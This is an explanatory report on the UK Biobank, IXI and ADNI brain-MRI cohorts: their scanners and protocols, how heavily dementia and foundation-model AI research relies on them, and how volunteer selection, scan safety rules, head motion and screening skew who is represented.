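# Who is in UK Biobank, IXI and ADNI, and how well medical imaging AI trained on them works for other people and scanners

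## What are UK Biobank, IXI and ADNI, and how is an imaging model tested?

UK Biobank, IXI and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) are three collections of medical scans that researchers use to train and test artificial intelligence (AI) for brain imaging. UK Biobank is a British health study of half a million people, a fifth of whom have had scans. IXI is a small set of brain scans from healthy adults in London. ADNI is a long-running North American study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Each is a cohort, meaning a group of people whom researchers recruit and measure under one study plan, although IXI fits this definition only loosely.

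All three use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which pictures soft tissue with a strong magnet and radio waves. Much of the AI work uses the T1-weighted scan, the standard structural image of the brain, in which grey and white matter are easy to tell apart. Scanners differ in magnetic field strength, which is usually 1.5 or 3 tesla (T). The stronger field gives a cleaner picture, and *Overview of ADNI MRI* (Jack, Arani and colleagues, 2024) puts the signal-to-noise ratio at 3T at double the 1.5T figure.

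### UK Biobank

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank wrote to 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with the National Health Service and invited them to one of 22 assessment centres in England, Scotland and Wales. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* (Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 500,000 people, or 5.5%, joined, and that they do not represent the UK population. The volunteers answered questionnaires, gave biological samples and let the study follow their health records. UK Biobank was set up to find out why some people develop common diseases and others do not. This requires a very large number of participants, because only a small share of any healthy group will develop a given disease.

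UK Biobank's first pilot scan took place in Cheadle, near Manchester, in April 2014. Centres in Newcastle, Reading and Bristol opened in 2017, 2018 and 2020, and the 100,000th participant was scanned in July 2025, according to the timeline in UK Biobank's *More than 1,300 peer-reviewed scientific papers have been published using imaging data*. The imaging study cost more than £60 million, McCool reports in *UK Biobank completes world's largest population imaging study*. Up to 60,000 people are now returning for a second visit, two to seven years after the first. Because recruitment ended years before most of the scanning, participants are older in the images than their recruitment ages suggest. Those who had attended by early 2020 were on average 55 when they joined the study and 64 when they were scanned.

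Every centre scans the brain with the same equipment, a Siemens Skyra 3T scanner with a 32-channel head coil (the antenna around the head that picks up the signal). The centres also use the same software, tuning methods and scan settings, and a physicist checks the machines regularly. The brain session lasts about 35 minutes. The T1-weighted scan takes just under five minutes and divides the head into one-millimetre cubes called voxels. The rest of the session goes to other kinds of image, including scans of white-matter wiring and brain activity. A separate 1.5T Siemens machine images the heart and abdomen.

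For the first three years, UK Biobank had only one brain scanner, in Cheadle (Smith, Alfaro-Almagro and Miller, 2024, *UK Biobank Brain Imaging Documentation*). The January 2017 release covered 10,000 people and came out before the Newcastle site opened, so any model that used it learned from a single machine. The protocol has still changed a little over time, and the documentation lists eight phases.

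Any bona fide researcher in any country, academic or commercial, could apply to use the data for a defined health research project in the public interest, according to Littlejohns and colleagues. Under the same rules, researchers had to return their results to UK Biobank. More recently, researchers have worked on the data in a cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform. UK Biobank closed that platform in April 2026. Someone had taken de-identified participant data from it and listed the data for sale on a consumer website, which breached the agreement with the researchers and their institutions (UK Biobank, *Oversight Committee Report*, 2026).

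Over the summer, UK Biobank planned a phased reopening from September, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), but the reopening was delayed. On 22 October, its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced that an independent security firm had passed the platform and that UK Biobank was waiting for official approval, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* announced a briefing for users on 16 December about a staged reopening. In July, UK Biobank expected its next data release in the first half of 2027, according to its help page *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026).

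### IXI

IXI is a set of nearly 600 scans from healthy people at three London hospitals. It is named after Information eXtraction from Images, a project that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded. The project studied image analysis and did not follow the participants' health afterwards. RRID's *IXI dataset*, an entry in a registry of research resources, lists the scanner at each hospital: a Philips 3T at Hammersmith Hospital, a Philips 1.5T at Guy's Hospital and a GE 1.5T at the Institute of Psychiatry. The set includes T1-weighted images, two other kinds of structural scan, images of blood vessels, and diffusion scans, which trace the movement of water through tissue.

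IXI is convenient because anyone can download the files under a Creative Commons licence, without applying for access or justifying a project. This is especially useful to a student with a new method, and it helps explain why researchers so often use such a small collection alongside UK Biobank, which is more than a hundred times larger.

### ADNI

ADNI began in 2004 to give drug companies measurements that would show whether a treatment was slowing Alzheimer's disease and would be comparable across all the hospitals in a trial. The study therefore enrols older people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (MCI, a measurable decline in memory or thinking short of dementia) or Alzheimer's dementia. Many participants return for repeat scans over several years. The current phase, ADNI4, began enrolling in 2023 and will take up to 1,500 people at more than 60 research centres in the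 United States and Canada, according to ADNI. Researchers get the data through an online account with the archive that stores it.

The scanning protocol has changed with every round of funding, and Jack and colleagues trace the changes:

- ADNI 1 (2004 to 2009) used 1.5T machines at all sites, because that was the clinical standard. About a quarter of participants also had a 3T scan for comparison.
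- ADNI GO and ADNI 2 (2009 to 2016) put newcomers on 3T machines, while people who stayed on from ADNI 1 kept their old 1.5T scanner. Extra scans depended on the make of the machine: brain activity on Philips, diffusion on GE, blood flow on Siemens.
- ADNI 3 (2016 to 2023) was entirely 3T, with the same seven kinds of scan on all makes as far as possible.
- ADNI4 has nine kinds of scan, and some sites are adding very fast versions of the T1-weighted one.

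Older images still make up a large part of the collection. About 35% of the T1-weighted series that had passed quality control by April 2024 (6,053 of 17,141) date from ADNI 1.

ADNI standardises its scans less strictly than UK Biobank does. A central laboratory at the Mayo Clinic sends each site an electronic protocol for its particular scanner, certifies the machine, and checks every series it receives. But GE scanners still use a different sequence of radio pulses for T1-weighted images than Siemens and Philips scanners do. Jack and colleagues warn that differences remain and that users should adjust for them. ADNI's *MRI Scanner Protocols* advises users to assume that one person's scans from before and after a change of scanner are not compatible.

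### The three side by side

The mean ages in the table come from *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues, 2026), which compiled 18 public datasets. The number in brackets is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ages are.

| | UK Biobank | IXI | ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causes of common diseases | Image-analysis research | Measurements for Alzheimer's drug trials |
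| People | 500,000 recruited, 100,000 with scans | Nearly 600, all healthy | 1,817 in the 2026 compilation; up to 1,500 in ADNI4 |
| Mean age at scan, years | 64.9 (7.7) | 48.7 (16.5) | 74.7 (7.6) |
| Scanning sites | Four centres in England | Three London hospitals | More than 60 centres in the US and Canada |
| Brain scanners | Identical Siemens Skyra 3T | Philips 3T, Philips 1.5T, GE 1.5T | GE, Philips and Siemens; 1.5T at first, 3T only since 2016 |
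| Protocol | Same settings at every centre | Varies with the hospital's machine | Common plan, adapted to each make and revised each phase |
| Access | Application for a defined project; closed since April 2026, staged reopening under way | Free download | Online account |

People often call such collections "homogeneous", which can mean that the participants, the places or the scanners are alike. Participants may share an age range, ancestry, level of schooling or state of health. Places may be alike because they are in one country, belong to one health system, or are a few clinics with the same habits. Scanners may share a make, field strength and settings. More variety in one of these respects does not by itself bring more variety in the others. UK Biobank deliberately uses matching scanners from one manufacturer, and all its centres are in one country. IXI used different scanners, but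 everyone in it was healthy and was scanned in the same city. Each hospital had only one scanner, so a difference between the Guy's and Hammersmith images could come from the scanner or from the people who went there. ADNI has dozens of sites and scanners from three manufacturers, but its participants are older North Americans who volunteered for dementia research.

### How a model learns, and how researchers test it

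A computer stores a T1-weighted scan as a block of numbers, one for the brightness of each voxel. The scans that Yu and colleagues prepared measured 197 by 233 by 189 voxels, or about 8.7 million numbers each. The model is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the usual form of training, each scan comes with a label, such as the person's age or diagnosis. The training program uses the formula to estimate the label, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many passes through the scans, the model can estimate age or diagnosis from patterns of brightness.

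The simplest model in that comparison uses 178 volumes, areas and thicknesses of brain regions instead of voxels. Other software measures these first, and the model only has to learn how much weight to give each one. Foundation models, by contrast, are large models that developers first pretrain on many scans, which requires no labels. In one common method, the program hides three quarters of each scan and trains the model to fill in the missing parts. Developers then fine-tune the model for a particular task by training it further on a smaller, labelled set of scans.

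A model can do well on the scans it was trained on by memorising them, so researchers hold some people back for testing. An internal test uses held-out people from the training cohort, while external validation uses people from a cohort that supplied no training data. Yu and colleagues trained an Alzheimer's disease model on 1,453 ADNI participants, tested it internally on another 364, and then tested it on seven outside cohorts. Some outside cohorts resemble the training cohort more than others. The largest of the seven pools patients from American research centres much like ADNI's, while another is Australian.

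Either test can mislead if the same people appear in both the training and test data. ADNI has about three and a half scans per person in this compilation, and if one of them goes into training and another into the test, the model may recognise the individual brain. The scans therefore have to be split by person, as they were here. The overlap can also come from pretraining. Yu and colleagues left a rival foundation model, BrainIAC, out of their Alzheimer's comparison because its pretraining data included several of the cohorts they were using as outside tests.

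Studies in this field often report four measures of success. One is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2, the patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. The AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If every score rose by the same amount at a new hospital, the AUC would stay the same, even though a fixed cut-off would now label too many people as patients.

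Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on each class. In a group of 90 healthy people and 10 patients, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The Dice score is used for models that outline structures such as a tumour or a brain region. It is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the model marks 100 voxels, the reference has 120 and they share 88, the score is 176 divided by 220, or 0.8.

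The usual measure for age prediction is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error in years. If three predictions are 2 years too high, 3 too low and 4 too high, the MAE is 3. An MAE is hard to interpret without knowing how widely ages vary in the dataset. Guessing the average age for everyone, without using the scans, would give an MAE of about six or seven years in UK Biobank and 13 or 14 in IXI, so the same MAE is harder to achieve in IXI.

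Yu and colleagues' best age model, trained mostly on UK Biobank, had an MAE of 2.54 years on held-out UK Biobank participants and 4.19 years on healthy people from outside cohorts, including ADNI. ADNI's ages are spread about as widely as UK Biobank's, so age spread probably doesn't explain the larger error. The larger error could instead come from testing on people who are ten years older on average, from other hospitals or from other scanners, but a single external test changes all of these at once and can't separate their effects.

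## How much brain-imaging AI depends on these datasets?

ADNI supplies the data for most research on AI that diagnoses or predicts Alzheimer's disease. UK Biobank is more important for pretraining, because it is far larger than any other public collection of brain scans. IXI is too small for either purpose, but researchers often use it to test image-processing methods.

### ADNI in dementia research

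*Artificial intelligence for diagnostic and prognostic neuroimaging in dementia* (Borchert, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest count. It reviews 255 studies, found by searching seven literature databases up to January 2021, that applied machine learning to brain images or recordings of the brain's electrical activity to diagnose dementia and related diseases or predict their course. ADNI data appeared in 181 of the studies (71%). Local data, such as scans from the researchers' own hospital, appeared in 69, and no other single dataset appeared in more than five. Only 22 studies used more than one dataset, so the rest could not test their models on an independent cohort.

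Researchers in many countries use ADNI. Of all the studies in the review, 26% had a first author at a Chinese institution and 17% had one at an American institution. Even if every American study used ADNI, about three quarters of the ADNI studies would still have come from other countries.

The choice of dataset also affects which diseases researchers study. Almost all the studies that used ADNI were about Alzheimer's. Only two studies in the review focused on vascular dementia, which results from damage to the brain's blood supply. Researchers who included patients with other dementias mostly had to rely on local clinics, and their studies typically had 60 to 100 patients.

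More recent reviews show no clear fall in ADNI's share:

- *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) puts it at about 69% of studies that combine several kinds of data, such as MRI, genetics and cognitive tests. Studies with one kind of data drew on a wider range of sources.
- *Comparative Diagnostic Accuracy of AI-Assisted Fluorine-18 Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* (2025) covers 38 studies of MRI and of scans that show how the brain uses sugar. ADNI was the only source in 28 of them, and five more combined it with local data.
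- *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* (2025) covers models that predict which people with MCI will develop dementia. Of 62 studies, 55 (89%) used ADNI.

These percentages don't form a trend, because each review covers a different kind of study. The closest comparison is between studies of prognosis. In Borchert and colleagues' review, 45 of 54 such studies (83%) used ADNI, compared with 89% in the later review.

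Studies that use other cohorts mostly use ADNI too. *Vision and convolutional transformers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (2025) reviews models built on the transformer, a type of neural network. Its table of data sources lists 63 studies that used ADNI, 18 that used OASIS (a group of American brain-scan datasets) and six that used AIBL (an Australian study of ageing). All six AIBL studies and 17 of the 18 OASIS studies also used ADNI.

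Two Alzheimer's classifiers follow the same pattern. *MVMGNN* (2026) built its model on ADNI and used OASIS and AIBL as outside datasets. *AdaptAD* (2026) trained on 597 ADNI participants and tested on 993 from OASIS-3. ADNI uses scanners from three manufacturers, but 437 of those 597 people were scanned on Siemens machines, so a selection from ADNI can be less varied in scanners than ADNI itself.

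Many studies don't test their models on outside data. Of the 62 studies on MCI, 47 developed a model without validating it externally. *Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2026), a review of AI for repeated scans of any organ, found no external validation in 76.5% of studies.

Heavy dependence on one cohort seems to occur mainly in dementia research, and brain-imaging AI as a whole may be externally validated more often. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026), which covers a wider range of work, found external validation in 69 of 91 studies. It classed only nine as relying on public datasets, against 60 with data from several centres, though these categories are a little uncertain because ADNI is both public and multicentre.

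### The other public Alzheimer's datasets

Researchers have a limited choice of alternatives to ADNI. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets*, listed 24 datasets that researchers can download or apply for. They used the term "Alzheimer's dataset" loosely, including UK Biobank, which recruited from the general population, and IXI, which contains only healthy people.

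In the abstract, North America accounts for 55.6% of the datasets and the United States alone for 66.7%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same total. The American figure matches the 16 of 24 datasets led by American institutions. For the continents, Singhal and colleagues say they divided each multinational dataset among the countries taking part, so the shares should add up to 100%. Instead, they add up to 113.9%: 55.6% for North America, 36.1% for Europe, 11.1% for South America, 8.3% for Asia and 2.8% for Africa. These shares match 20, 13, 4, 3 and 1 out of 36, so the denominator was probably not 24. The count of American-led datasets is therefore more reliable than the continental shares. Coverage outside the West is thin by either measure: Nigeria is the only African country on the map, and Japan and Israel are the only Asian ones.

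The ethnicity figures have a similar problem. Only 12 of the 24 datasets report ethnicity, and in nine of those 12, more than 80% of participants are White. The abstract gives this as nine out of 24, which counts the datasets that don't report ethnicity. Two of the other three datasets with ethnicity data are J-ADNI, a Japanese counterpart of ADNI whose participants are all Asian, and BrainLat, whose participants are all Hispanic or Latino.

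Singhal and colleagues compiled the list by asking five chatbots for datasets in March and April 2025 and checking the answers by hand. DeepSeek returned 20 of the final 24, Perplexity eight, Gemini and Copilot five each, and ChatGPT two. Most of the chatbots returned well-known datasets such as ADNI and OASIS. None returned HABS-HD, an American study with large Hispanic and African American groups, so it is missing from the list and from the percentages above.

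From this, Singhal and colleagues infer a feedback loop. Chatbots are trained on published text, in which ADNI appears thousands of times, so they recommend ADNI. Researchers then use and cite it more, and later chatbots are trained on those papers too. This is plausible, but Singhal and colleagues did not track researchers' choices over time, and their numbers conflict. They report that the chatbots found Western datasets 78% of the time and others 23%. Most of the datasets on their list were Western, so the overall rate should be far higher than the 33% they found (40 correct finds out of a possible 120 across five chatbots). The chatbots were also free versions that newer models have since replaced. Chatbots can't have created ADNI's dominance, because Borchert and colleagues had already found it in a search that ended almost two years before ChatGPT's release.

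### UK Biobank in pretraining collections

Nobody seems to have made a similar count of how often brain-age researchers use UK Biobank. The organisation counts more than 1,300 papers based on its imaging data, but these cover every organ and method. The sizes of the available datasets show UK Biobank's importance to AI more clearly.

*A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 54 public datasets of structural brain scans from adults. Its total of 538,031 people includes all 500,000 members of UK Biobank, but only about 100,000 of them have had scans. The other 53 datasets have 38,031 people between them, so the corrected total is about 138,000, of which UK Biobank makes up 72%.

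Those smaller datasets contain most of the patients with specific brain diseases. The datasets on neurodegenerative disease include about 8,800 people, nearly half of them (4,068) in ADNI, by Luu and colleagues' figures. The stroke datasets include about 2,300 people, and the multiple sclerosis datasets only 319. A developer who pools all the datasets will therefore train mostly on UK Biobank's volunteers.

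The pretraining collection that Yu and colleagues assembled for their foundation models shows how lopsided the result can be:

| Source | Scans | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 67,294 | 96.3% |
| Human Connectome Project (healthy Americans) | 1,350 | 1.9% |
| CamCAN (healthy adults in Cambridge) | 653 | 0.9% |
| IXI | 581 | 0.8% |

Yu and colleagues left ADNI out of pretraining so they could use it for fine-tuning and testing. Their Alzheimer's models were therefore pretrained almost entirely on one British cohort and trained for diagnosis entirely on one North American cohort.

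*A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) describes Alcmaeon, a larger model that draws on more sources and was pretrained on about 425,717 images. One participant can account for several of these images, because they include different kinds of scan and maps that software calculates from the scans, such as estimates of nerve-fibre density.

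Mamalakis and colleagues first trained Alcmaeon on UK Biobank alone, and the later stages built on that training. They next added healthy participants from HABS-HD, followed by ADNI and two other studies of neurodegenerative disease. They then added scans of children and psychiatric cohorts, and finally scans of brain tumours.

### IXI as a test set

IXI is useful for tasks in which the scans themselves contain the right answer, so no diagnosis is needed. In image synthesis, a model turns one kind of scan into another. IXI includes several kinds of scan for the same person, so a researcher can have the model generate a T2-weighted image (in which fluid looks bright) from a T1-weighted one and compare the result with the real T2-weighted scan. In super-resolution, the researcher lowers the quality of a good scan and measures how well the model restores it.

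Registration means shifting and bending one brain image until it lines up with another. Healthy brains are a convenient first test because they have no tumours or surgical cavities to complicate the match. IXI can also supply "normal" scans for models that learn what a healthy brain looks like and then flag anything unusual.

The same dataset can be used for training in one project and testing in another. Yu and colleagues included IXI in their pretraining data, while Mamalakis and colleagues used it as an external test of image synthesis. A researcher who tests a pretrained model on IXI may therefore be using scans that were in its training data.

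IXI is not a neutral standard of normality either. Luu and colleagues found that its three scanners differ in voxel spacing, brightness and how much of the head they cover, and that the Philips 1.5T machine contributed the most scans. They also compared 54 healthy people from IXI with 125 from another public dataset, NFBS. They processed all the scans the same way, removing the skull, evening out the brightness and aligning each brain to a standard template. They then used a neural network trained on ordinary photographs to convert one slice from each scan into 1,024 numbers. The two groups still differed significantly on 859 of these numbers, or 84%. Luu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets' images that remained after processing, but the people differed too, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

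### Why researchers keep choosing them

Researchers use ADNI mainly because it has many kinds of information about the same people. A participant may have MRI and other brain scans, spinal-fluid measurements, genetic data and cognitive tests, often repeated over several years, so a hospital starting today would need years to collect anything similar. ADNI's size also helps, because neural networks need many examples. In their review, Borchert and colleagues link the rapid growth of neural networks in dementia research after 2017 to the size of ADNI. By contrast, all the studies they reviewed of electrical and magnetic brain recordings used local data, and most had fewer than 50 participants.

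UK Biobank has far more people than ADNI and scans them all in the same way. It records every participant's age, so a brain-age model needs no extra labelling by doctors. Access is another advantage of all three cohorts, although UK Biobank's is currently restricted. Hospital scans are much harder to share because of privacy law and the cost of removing personal details. In *Neuroimaging data repositories and AI-driven healthcare*, Lock, Tan and colleagues (2024) argue that these demands help explain why brain-scan repositories are mostly in North America and Europe. Rich countries can pay for them and have the laws to govern them.

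A shared dataset also lets researchers compare methods fairly. If two models are trained and tested on the same people, any difference in their scores is more likely to come from the models. Yu and colleagues used ADNI this way and found that a simple model based on measurements of brain regions diagnosed Alzheimer's about as well as large neural networks. It would have been hard to show this with separate studies at different hospitals, because one hospital's patients might have been easier to diagnose.

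Two studies that both use ADNI data may not be comparable. Of the 181 ADNI studies in Borchert and colleagues' review, 129 did not state which phase of the project they used, or whether their data came from J-ADNI. Two teams could therefore have used scans taken at different field strengths without readers knowing. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) adds that overlapping sites and repeat scans of the same people can make results on ADNI look better than they are.

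Heavy reuse also means that many papers can provide little independent evidence. If 50 teams report high accuracy on the same participants, they have tested only one group of patients. For this reason, Borchert and colleagues had to weight the studies by dataset and type of scan when they tried to combine the results statistically. Teams may also try many designs and publish the ones that score best on ADNI, some of which will happen to suit its participants and scanners. Across the MRI studies in the review, reported accuracy for diagnosing Alzheimer's ranged from 60.2% to 99.3%. The lower figures came from studies that also distinguished MCI from the other two groups, or that tested their model on an independent group of people.

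## Who was scanned, and who was left out?

UK Biobank, IXI and ADNI all consist of volunteers, who tend to be healthier, better educated and better off than people who turn down an invitation. Epidemiologists call this healthy volunteer bias. It is a form of selection bias, the error that arises when a study's participants differ systematically from the population it should describe. In an imaging study, people have to join, agree to a scan, pass a safety check and lie still long enough to give a usable picture, and illness can exclude them at any of these steps.

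### Joining UK Biobank

UK Biobank invited only people in its chosen age range who lived near an assessment centre. Most of the centres were in cities, so large parts of rural Britain received no invitations. In census data, people in that age range living near the centres were slightly more ethnically diverse, more deprived and in worse health than Britain as a whole.

The 5.5% who accepted were very different from the people eligible for an invitation. In the census, 4.4% of those who joined reported poor health, compared with about 9.3% of those eligible, even though those who joined were about three and a half years older on average. Some 90% of members owned their homes, compared with 74% of those eligible. Members were also better educated and more likely to be White. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was about half that of the UK population. The bias therefore comes mostly from who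 replied, so sending more letters of the same kind would probably have produced a larger cohort with the same bias.

### Returning for a scan

UK Biobank members needed a second invitation to join the imaging study. In each region with a scanning centre, UK Biobank contacts every member by email and post, except the few who have opted out or left the country. Scotland and Wales have no scanning centre.

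*Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* (Lyall, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) examined which members attended an imaging visit. By January 2021, 48,989 of the 502,490 members had attended, and 47,920 of them had been scanned. Staff judged the scanner unsafe for the other 1,069, about 2% of attendees.

That 2% understates the effect of the safety rules, because many people with pacemakers or other implants would have declined the invitation or learned before the visit that they could not be scanned. Some members had also died or become too ill to travel in the nine years, on average, between recruitment and scanning.

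All members answered health questions and had physical measurements taken when they joined. Lyall and colleagues used these data to compare the people who later had a scan with the roughly 450,000 who had not. The scanned group had been healthier on almost every measure. The table gives some of the differences, with the paper's log odds converted to ordinary odds.

| At recruitment | People who later had a scan, compared with the rest | Effect size |
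|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test (13 questions) | 0.8 points higher | 0.36 |
| Area deprivation score | 0.6 points lower (less deprived) | 0.21 |
| Age | 1.5 years younger | 0.19 |
| Body mass index | 0.9 lower | 0.18 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2.6 mmHg lower | 0.14 |
| University degree | Odds 1.9 times as high | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | Odds a third lower | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | Odds about half | 0.04 |
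| Coronary heart disease | Odds about half | 0.03 |
| White British | Odds 1.4 times as high | 0.03 |

The effect sizes in the first five rows are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The other rows use Cramér's *V*, a measure for yes-or-no characteristics on which 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The table omits minus signs.

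Lyall and colleagues describe the differences as small to moderate. In their abstract, they name deprivation as the largest, but the gap in reasoning scores is larger. UK Biobank added the reasoning test partway through recruitment, so only about a third of members took it at that stage.

It is fair to call the gap in blood pressure "small", but the word can mislead when applied to diseases. The effect size for diabetes is only 0.04, yet diabetes was about half as common in the scanned group. The effect size is so low partly because few people in either group had diabetes, so having it does little to predict who was scanned. Developers, however, need to know how many people with diabetes are in the training data, and the scanned group has about half as many as an equally large group of unscanned members. UK Biobank's members were also already healthier than the public.

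The scanned group and the other members differed less in ethnicity. The published odds and effect size imply that about 91% of the scanned group were White British, compared with 88% of the other members. UK Biobank was already less ethnically diverse than the population it had invited, and the scanned group was even less diverse.

The scanned group had lost some of its advantage by the time of the scan. Lyall and colleagues compared its health at that point with the health of unscanned members at recruitment. Diabetes was equally common in the two groups, and depression, neurological conditions and inflammatory conditions were slightly more common in the scanned group. But the scanned group was by then more than seven years older, on average, than the unscanned members had been at recruitment, so the equal diabetes rates suggest that it was still healthier for its age. It also kept most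 of its lead in reasoning (effect size 0.32).

Selection also weakened some associations between disease and thinking. The standardised association between heart disease and slower reactions was 0.026 among unscanned members but 0.009, about a third as large, among scanned members. The association between heart disease and reasoning was also slightly weaker in the scanned group, but Lyall and colleagues found no such difference for memory errors. The associations may be weaker because the heart patients who were well enough to return years later had milder disease to begin with. A researcher who used only the imaging participants would underestimate some of these associations.

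These comparisons cover roughly the first half of the imaging study, and the second half may differ. The full 100,000 people scanned are about 1.1% of those who received the original letter.

### Scans lost to movement

Even people who are scanned may not produce usable images, because head movement can cause problems when software processes the scans and can leave their data incomplete. *Head motion in the UK Biobank imaging subsample* (2024) reports the head movement of 52,951 participants during structural scans, diffusion scans and two kinds of brain-activity scan.

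Most of the physical and psychological traits in the analysis were associated with more movement in at least one kind of scan. The strongest association was for diabetes, during scans of the resting brain. People in poorer health were also less likely to have a complete set of images. The largest effect was for people with a past traumatic brain injury, whose odds of having complete data were 28% lower, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 8% to 44% lower).

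How much a person moves during a scan also seems fairly stable. Among 5,305 people scanned again an average of 2.6 years later, those who moved more the first time tended to move more the second time. A repeat scan therefore may not recover the missing data.

Discarding poor scans removes more of the participants with health problems, who were already scarce. It also leaves some of the association between poor health and movement in the remaining images, because that association held even among people with complete, usable data. A model trained to detect illness could then be responding partly to the effects of movement.

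### IXI

Far less information is available about the people in IXI. The IXI page on NITRC, an online catalogue of brain-imaging data and software, describes them as "normal, healthy subjects" and gives the number of hospitals and the types of scan. It does not explain how the hospitals found the volunteers or what they counted as healthy, and it gives no ethnic breakdown. It also does not give the number of people the hospitals approached, so the response rate cannot be calculated.

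IXI was collected in London, which is more ethnically mixed than most of Britain, so its volunteers could be more varied than UK Biobank's. They could also be unusually well educated if the hospitals recruited mainly among their own staff and students. A good result on IXI therefore can't show that a model works across ethnic or social groups unless the researcher also reports who was in the test.

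The requirement of good health probably makes the older participants less typical of their age than the younger ones, because most people of 30 have no serious illness, while many people of 75 have high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease. If IXI's hospitals turned such people away, a model that learned normal ageing from the older volunteers might treat the brain of an ordinary 75-year-old as abnormal.

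### Who enrolled in ADNI

ADNI's clinics find their own volunteers, so it has no response rate comparable to UK Biobank's. Records of volunteers begin at screening, when a clinic checks whether each person qualifies. Ashford, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Screening and enrollment of underrepresented ethnocultural and educational populations*, analysed all 3,739 people ADNI had screened by late 2020, of whom 2,286 enrolled.

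About 11% of those who enrolled were Latino, Black or Asian, compared with roughly a quarter of Americans aged 60 and over. The gap in education was wider. Only 15% had 12 or fewer years of education (high school at most), compared with 44% of older Americans. The abstract gives the national figure as 4%, evidently a misprint, since the census table has 43.7%.

The minority participants were also highly educated. Black and Latino participants averaged just over 15 years of education and Asian participants just over 17, compared with 16 for White participants. So recruiting more people from ethnic minorities did not by itself bring in many people with little schooling.

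ADNI has the fewest Black, Latino and Asian participants in the group that matters most for a diagnostic model, people with dementia. Of the 399 people who had Alzheimer's dementia when they enrolled, 17 were Black, 14 were Latino and 10 were Asian. A test set made from a fifth of the participants would include only three or four Black patients with dementia. Half of ADNI's Black participants had normal cognition, compared with 35% of its White participants, so Black people make up a smaller share of its patients than of its participants overall.

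Education also differs between diagnoses in ADNI. About 27% of participants with 12 or fewer years of schooling had dementia, compared with 16% of those with more schooling. A comparison of patients with healthy volunteers is therefore partly a comparison of people with different levels of education.

### Where ADNI lost people

ADNI's medical rules might seem the obvious reason for this narrow make-up. *Ferritin levels in the cerebrospinal fluid predict Alzheimer's disease outcomes*, a study that used ADNI data, lists the entry requirements for ADNI 1:

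- good general health and stable medication
- few symptoms of depression
- a low score on a checklist for signs that damaged blood vessels are causing the dementia
- at least six grades of school, or equivalent work experience
- fluent English or Spanish
- a "study partner" who spent ten hours a week in contact with the participant and could come to clinic visits

Some of these rules exclude common kinds of patient. Many people with dementia have damaged blood vessels as well as Alzheimer's disease, and Ashford and colleagues cite evidence that vascular disease contributes to dementia more often in Latino than in White patients. The partner rule is hard to meet for people who live alone or whose relatives can't take time off work.

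Yet most of the gap in education existed before formal screening, which added very little to it. Among people with 12 or fewer years of schooling, 40% failed screening, compared with 34% of those with more. If both groups had passed at the same rate, the less educated group would have been about 16% of those enrolled instead of 15%, still far below the national 44%.

Ashford and colleagues also found no significant difference in failure rates between ethnic groups. The rates were 35% for White people, 37% for Black people, 34% for Latinos and 30% for Asians. They suggest that the clinics either did not approach enough people from minorities or lost them at an earlier, informal check. Mistrust of researchers, stigma and competing demands on people's time are also well-known barriers to taking part.

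A pilot recruitment drive late in ADNI 3 gives some idea of who an earlier check removes. *A Protocol for the Inclusion of Minoritized Persons in Alzheimer Disease Research* reports that 2,079 people who had responded to outreach filled in an online form, and 790 (38%) appeared ineligible. The most common reason was a serious or unstable illness, which 427 people reported, while 300 were outside the age range of 55 to 90 and 289 had an implant or metal in the body. Some people had more than one of these reasons. Most of those who gave their ethnicity were Black or Latino, but there is no comparison with White applicants, so we can't tell from these figures whether the rules affect minorities more.

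*The ADNI4 Digital Study* (Miller, Diaz and colleagues, 2024) compares medical exclusions among people who first signed up online for ADNI4, the current phase. Of the participants from under-represented groups, 23% had a medical reason for exclusion, compared with 21% of the others. This suggests that the medical exclusion rules affect both groups about equally, but ADNI4's rules are looser than those of earlier phases, and the comparison includes only people who had already chosen to join an online study.

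Screening can also be unequal in ways that ADNI's failure rates don't show. *Disparities by Race and Ethnicity Among Adults* examined a separate trial, for people with no symptoms of Alzheimer's, and found that the first screening visit excluded 39.5% of Hispanic volunteers and 26.2% of White ones. The memory and thinking tests alone excluded 31% of Black volunteers and 16% of White ones.

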